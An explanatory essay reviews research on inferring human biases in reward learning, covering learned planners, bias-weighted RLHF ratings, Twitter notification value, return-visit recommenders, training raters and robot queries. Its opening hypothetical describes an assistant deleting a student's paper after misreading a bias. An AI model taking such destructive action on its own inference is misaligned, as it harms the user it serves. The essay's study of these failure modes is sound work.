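A designer who knows which way people tend to err still has to work out why a particular person erred, and by how much. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) warns against correcting for the wrong bias, using the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several nights of writing. The student probably underestimated the work, but a learner built on the assumption that people overvalue immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

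### Learning the bias from behaviour

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias instead of assuming one. They used a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person would do in each square. If they know the reward function, they can adjust the network until its predictions match the person's behaviour. They can then keep the network fixed and, on a new map, adjust the reward function until the predictions match there too.

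Behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from a reward function, so the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way on all similar tasks, and combined this with one of two others:

- **Some known rewards.** The learner knows what the person wanted in some tasks. It learns the planner from those and uses it to infer the rewards in the rest.
- **Near-rationality.** The learner first trains the network to imitate a perfectly rational planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

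They tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated people in gridworlds, including hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners and people who misjudged how often their moves would go wrong. Half of the 12 also made random errors. The table shows the reward a robot would earn by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The "exact" column gives the results of using a direct calculation that assumes a rational person in place of the network.

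| Simulated person | Network, assumes perfect rationality | Network, assumes noisy rationality | Learned, some known rewards | Learned, near-rationality | Exact, assumes rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 72 |
| Perfectly rational | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 | 98 |
| Short-sighted | 83 | 77 | 81 | 83 | 88 |
| Noisy-rational | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter with random errors | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 | 48 |

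On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But the exact calculation beat both learned planners for all six people who made no random errors, even though it ignored the biases that five of them had. For these people, the network's approximate planning did more harm than ignoring the biases. The test was also easy, because a biased person often still reached the best square, and a robot that knows where that square is can score well.

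The exact calculation failed when people made many random errors. A version that allowed for such errors might have done better, but the researchers did not report one.

Learning the planner also took a lot of data. Each method used behaviour from 8,000 maps, and the first needed known rewards for 7,000 of them. No real person would demonstrate that many tasks, and people may use different shortcuts in different tasks. The second method still relied heavily on assuming rationality. Without the step of imitating a rational planner, it earned only 3% of the maximum reward.

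### Lowering β where a bias is likely

A robot can estimate β separately for each push, and Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do something similar for ratings of text. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The method then computes:

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

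Here θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of two datasets, the researchers used θ = 0.4 and k = 30. A choice with D = 0.2 then has a β of almost 1, while one with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05 and barely affects training.

One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose three raters choose the impossible answer and one chooses the correct one. If β is 1 for everyone, the reward model scores the impossible answer 1.1 higher. Any other shared β changes the size of the gap, but the impossible answer still scores higher. If β is 0.05 for the three suspect ratings and 1 for the other, the reward model scores the correct answer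 about 2.4 higher. Lowering β only for suspect ratings can therefore reverse the result, whereas lowering it for every choice in the rug example only delayed the wrong conclusion.

The researchers trained chatbots on ratings with this three-to-one ratio, covering 29 kinds of bias. Training with the variable β raised a chatbot's accuracy on test questions from 42.4% to 67.6%, while training with a fixed β lowered it to about 1.7%.

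The judge has to assess the rater's choice as well as the question. On the smaller dataset, accuracy was 54.6% when D depended on the chosen answer. When D depended only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, accuracy was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. A rule based on the question alone discards useful evidence from raters who answer tricky questions correctly.

The researchers generated the biased ratings for these tests themselves, using questions with known correct answers, rather than collecting ratings from people. The results also depended on how often the judge was right. The method raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β for the 21 kinds of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time. The gain was at most 1 point for the four kinds where the judge was right less than 55% of the time. A judge that can spot the biased answer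 could perhaps supply the training labels itself, but the researchers did not compare their method with this simpler one.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model override what people said may be paternalistic. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good answer for the Linda puzzle, which has a logically correct solution. It is less convincing for personal advice, where a judge might treat a wish for reassurance as a bias even if the rater would still want reassurance on reflection.

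### Trusting one signal on Twitter

A designer who cannot model every kind of behaviour may still be confident about one. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) applied this idea to Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. They treated "value" as a hidden property that each notification either has or lacks for a user, and assumed that users never press "See less often" on a notification they value. This assumption let them use button presses to interpret other behaviour.

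For example, suppose users press the button on 2% of the notifications they do not value. If they press it on 0.6% of the notifications they open, then they do not value 30% of those and value the other 70%. If they press it on 0.1% of the notifications they reply to, then they value 95% of those.

The method can recover the probability of value from users' behaviour under three conditions:

- Whatever else a user did, their chance of pressing the button depends on whether they value the notification.
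- Pressing the button does not cause any of the other behaviours in the model.
- Once a user has pressed it, their earlier clicks and opens give no further information about value.

The learner also needs an estimate of how often users open notifications they value. The researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones were valuable. If users opened 1% of the random notifications and 3% of the chosen ones, the estimate would be 5%. The researchers call this a rough heuristic. It may fail because an algorithm trained to attract clicks may increase them without increasing value, which is the problem the model was supposed to solve.

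An early version of the model treated opening a notification as evidence against value. Users often open a notification to find out what it is before pressing "See less often", and the model had left out this connection. Suppose they press the button on 4% of the unwanted notifications they open, instead of 2%. If they press it on 1.2% of all those they open, 30% were unwanted, but a model that assumes 2% infers 60%. After the researchers added the connection, the model gave these probabilities:

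| What the user did | Probability that they valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it in the app | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 69% |
| Watched a video in the tweet | 77% |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 84% |
| Replied to the tweet | 93% |

Milli and colleagues list five kinds of evidence that could support such a measure:

- The platform records enough kinds of behaviour to capture what "value" means.
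- Users act for the reasons the model assumes.
- The relationships within the model make sense.
- The results agree with other measures, such as surveys.
- Using the measure has good consequences.

They tested only the third, by checking that the probabilities and their order seemed reasonable. They had considered the second when choosing which signal to trust, and rejected "favourites" because people also use them as bookmarks or to end a conversation.

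The figure for replies looks doubtful, since Epstein and colleagues later found almost no relation between replies on the same platform and users' stated values. The two studies measured different things, but someone who replies angrily or gives in to a tempting video may never press "See less often". The model would then count both users as having valued what they saw.

### Using return visits as evidence

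A hindsight rating waits for the outcome of a decision, and a recommender can similarly wait to see whether a user comes back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, model how often a user returns:

rate of return = usual rate + sum over past visits of (short-lived pull + lasting pull)

The short-lived pull comes from moreish content and the lasting pull from useful content, and both fade exponentially. Suppose a moreish session and a useful one each lead to 0.4 extra visits on average, with pulls that fade at rates of 2 and 0.1 per day. Immediately afterwards, the moreish session adds 0.8 visits per day and the useful one adds 0.04. Three days later, the moreish session adds 0.002 visits per day and the useful one adds 0.03.

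In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, session lengths are not enough to tell a platform that people keep using on impulse from one they find interesting. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it is possible to tell them apart from the timing of return visits. They tested their method only on synthetic data, where recommending what it identified as useful gave users much more value than maximizing engagement.

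The model leaves out long-term addiction, which could make people return for weeks to a platform that does them no good. A learner that treats every lasting effect as value would misinterpret habits like those Allcott and colleagues found in people's app use.

Return visits have also worked as a signal on a real platform. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes Maystre and colleagues' audio recommender, which predicts on how many of the next 60 days a user will return to a particular podcast, album or playlist. It increased engagement with the app in repeated A/B tests. A platform may therefore lose little by optimizing for the longer term, but the extra engagement does not show that listeners were better off.

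### Teaching people to fit the model

Designers can also keep the human model and change how people give feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game in which a van collects points on its way to a destination. Participants compared pairs of short paths, and the researchers tried to make their choices follow either summed reward (the points collected on the path) or regret (which also depends on the points the van could still earn).

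| What the researchers changed | People per group | Did choices move towards summed reward? | Did choices move towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's summed reward or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people the rule in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people the rule, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

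Displaying the numbers is impractical outside an experiment because it requires already knowing the reward function. Changing the question is much easier. Instead of asking "Which path do you prefer?", the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect, and it was small.

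People who had learned the regret rule found it harder to concentrate in the new game than those who had learned summed reward, and were less confident that they could apply their rule. The researchers suspect fatigue. People's choices were also already closer to regret without training, which left less room for improvement.

Training people to fit the model did not always improve the reward functions inferred from their choices. In the original game, participants who had learned the summed-reward rule followed it closely, but the inferred reward functions led to good behaviour less often than those inferred from untrained people. The researchers think this happened because choices based on summed reward can fit several different reward functions. In the new game, regret training improved the inferred reward functions even though it had not moved people's choices towards regret. With ten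 people per group, it is hard to tell why.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Their experiment could not really test this, because they had told participants how many points everything was worth. Participants did not always agree with the rule they had learned. They rated how often they agreed that the path the rule favoured was better, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and the average was 4.2 for summed reward and 6.3 for regret. People who follow a rule they often disagree with may give very consistent ratings, and a developer could mistake that consistency for a clear preference. So it seems safer to start with a model close to how people already judge.

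The researchers also suggest collecting both kinds of judgment, since each can provide information the other lacks. For example, judgments based on summed reward show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judgments based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

People can attend to only a few things at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget how close it comes to another person. The robot could ask for another demonstration, but that returns the problem to someone who has already struggled with it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot ask for comparisons instead:

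1. The robot uses variation in the demonstrations to identify features that the person neglected, and a language model to identify features that are irrelevant to the task.
2. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter.
3. It asks the person to compare two paths, chosen so that the answer should reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. Since it is now most uncertain about the neglected features, its questions focus on those.
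4. It can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on these.

Suppose careless demonstrations leave the robot 95% sure that the person doesn't mind the cup coming close to people, when the person does mind. If each correct answer shifts the odds by a factor of 2.7, three correct answers only bring the robot back to about 50%. If it had first discarded its mistaken conclusion and started at 50%, the same three answers would have made it 95% sure that the person minds.

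In simulations, correcting the robot's beliefs in this way improved performance over a standard method that kept the original beliefs, by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten. Merker and colleagues then tested the method with 12 people. Correcting the beliefs and explaining the questions each improved the inferred reward function, and doing both worked better than either alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. People who answered the questions reported much less physical effort than a separate group who had guided a robot by hand, but the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

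The 12-person study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, the robot had to make this list itself, and it sometimes discarded information about a feature the person had demonstrated well.

Another drawback of explanations is that, under the human model, people told to focus on certain features ignore all the others, so their answers give no information about how to balance the two. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the robot asked more questions. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

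### Simulated raters are too rational

Testing these repairs properly requires data on how people choose, which is expensive to collect. Researchers sometimes use language models to simulate people, as Liang and colleagues did when they trained their shopping chatbots. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared models' predictions with people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10.

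When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which gamble a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the gamble that paid more on average. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that strategy, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When asked to choose as if it were a participant, GPT-4o made similarly rational choices. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, it gave answers closer to what people had chosen.

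Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational, but they also correlated less with people's choices. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

A developer who tests a human model on simulated raters like these could conclude that people are more rational than they are, and see little need for a repair. People also tend to overestimate how rational others are, so they might find the simulated choices realistic and miss the problem. In a second experiment, GPT-4o inferred people's preferences from their choices, and its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with human participants' inferences. Comparing the simulated choices with recorded human choices, as Liu and colleagues did, is a better test than asking human judges. They used models from 2024, and newer ones may predict people more accurately, but a developer would have to repeat the comparison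 to find out.
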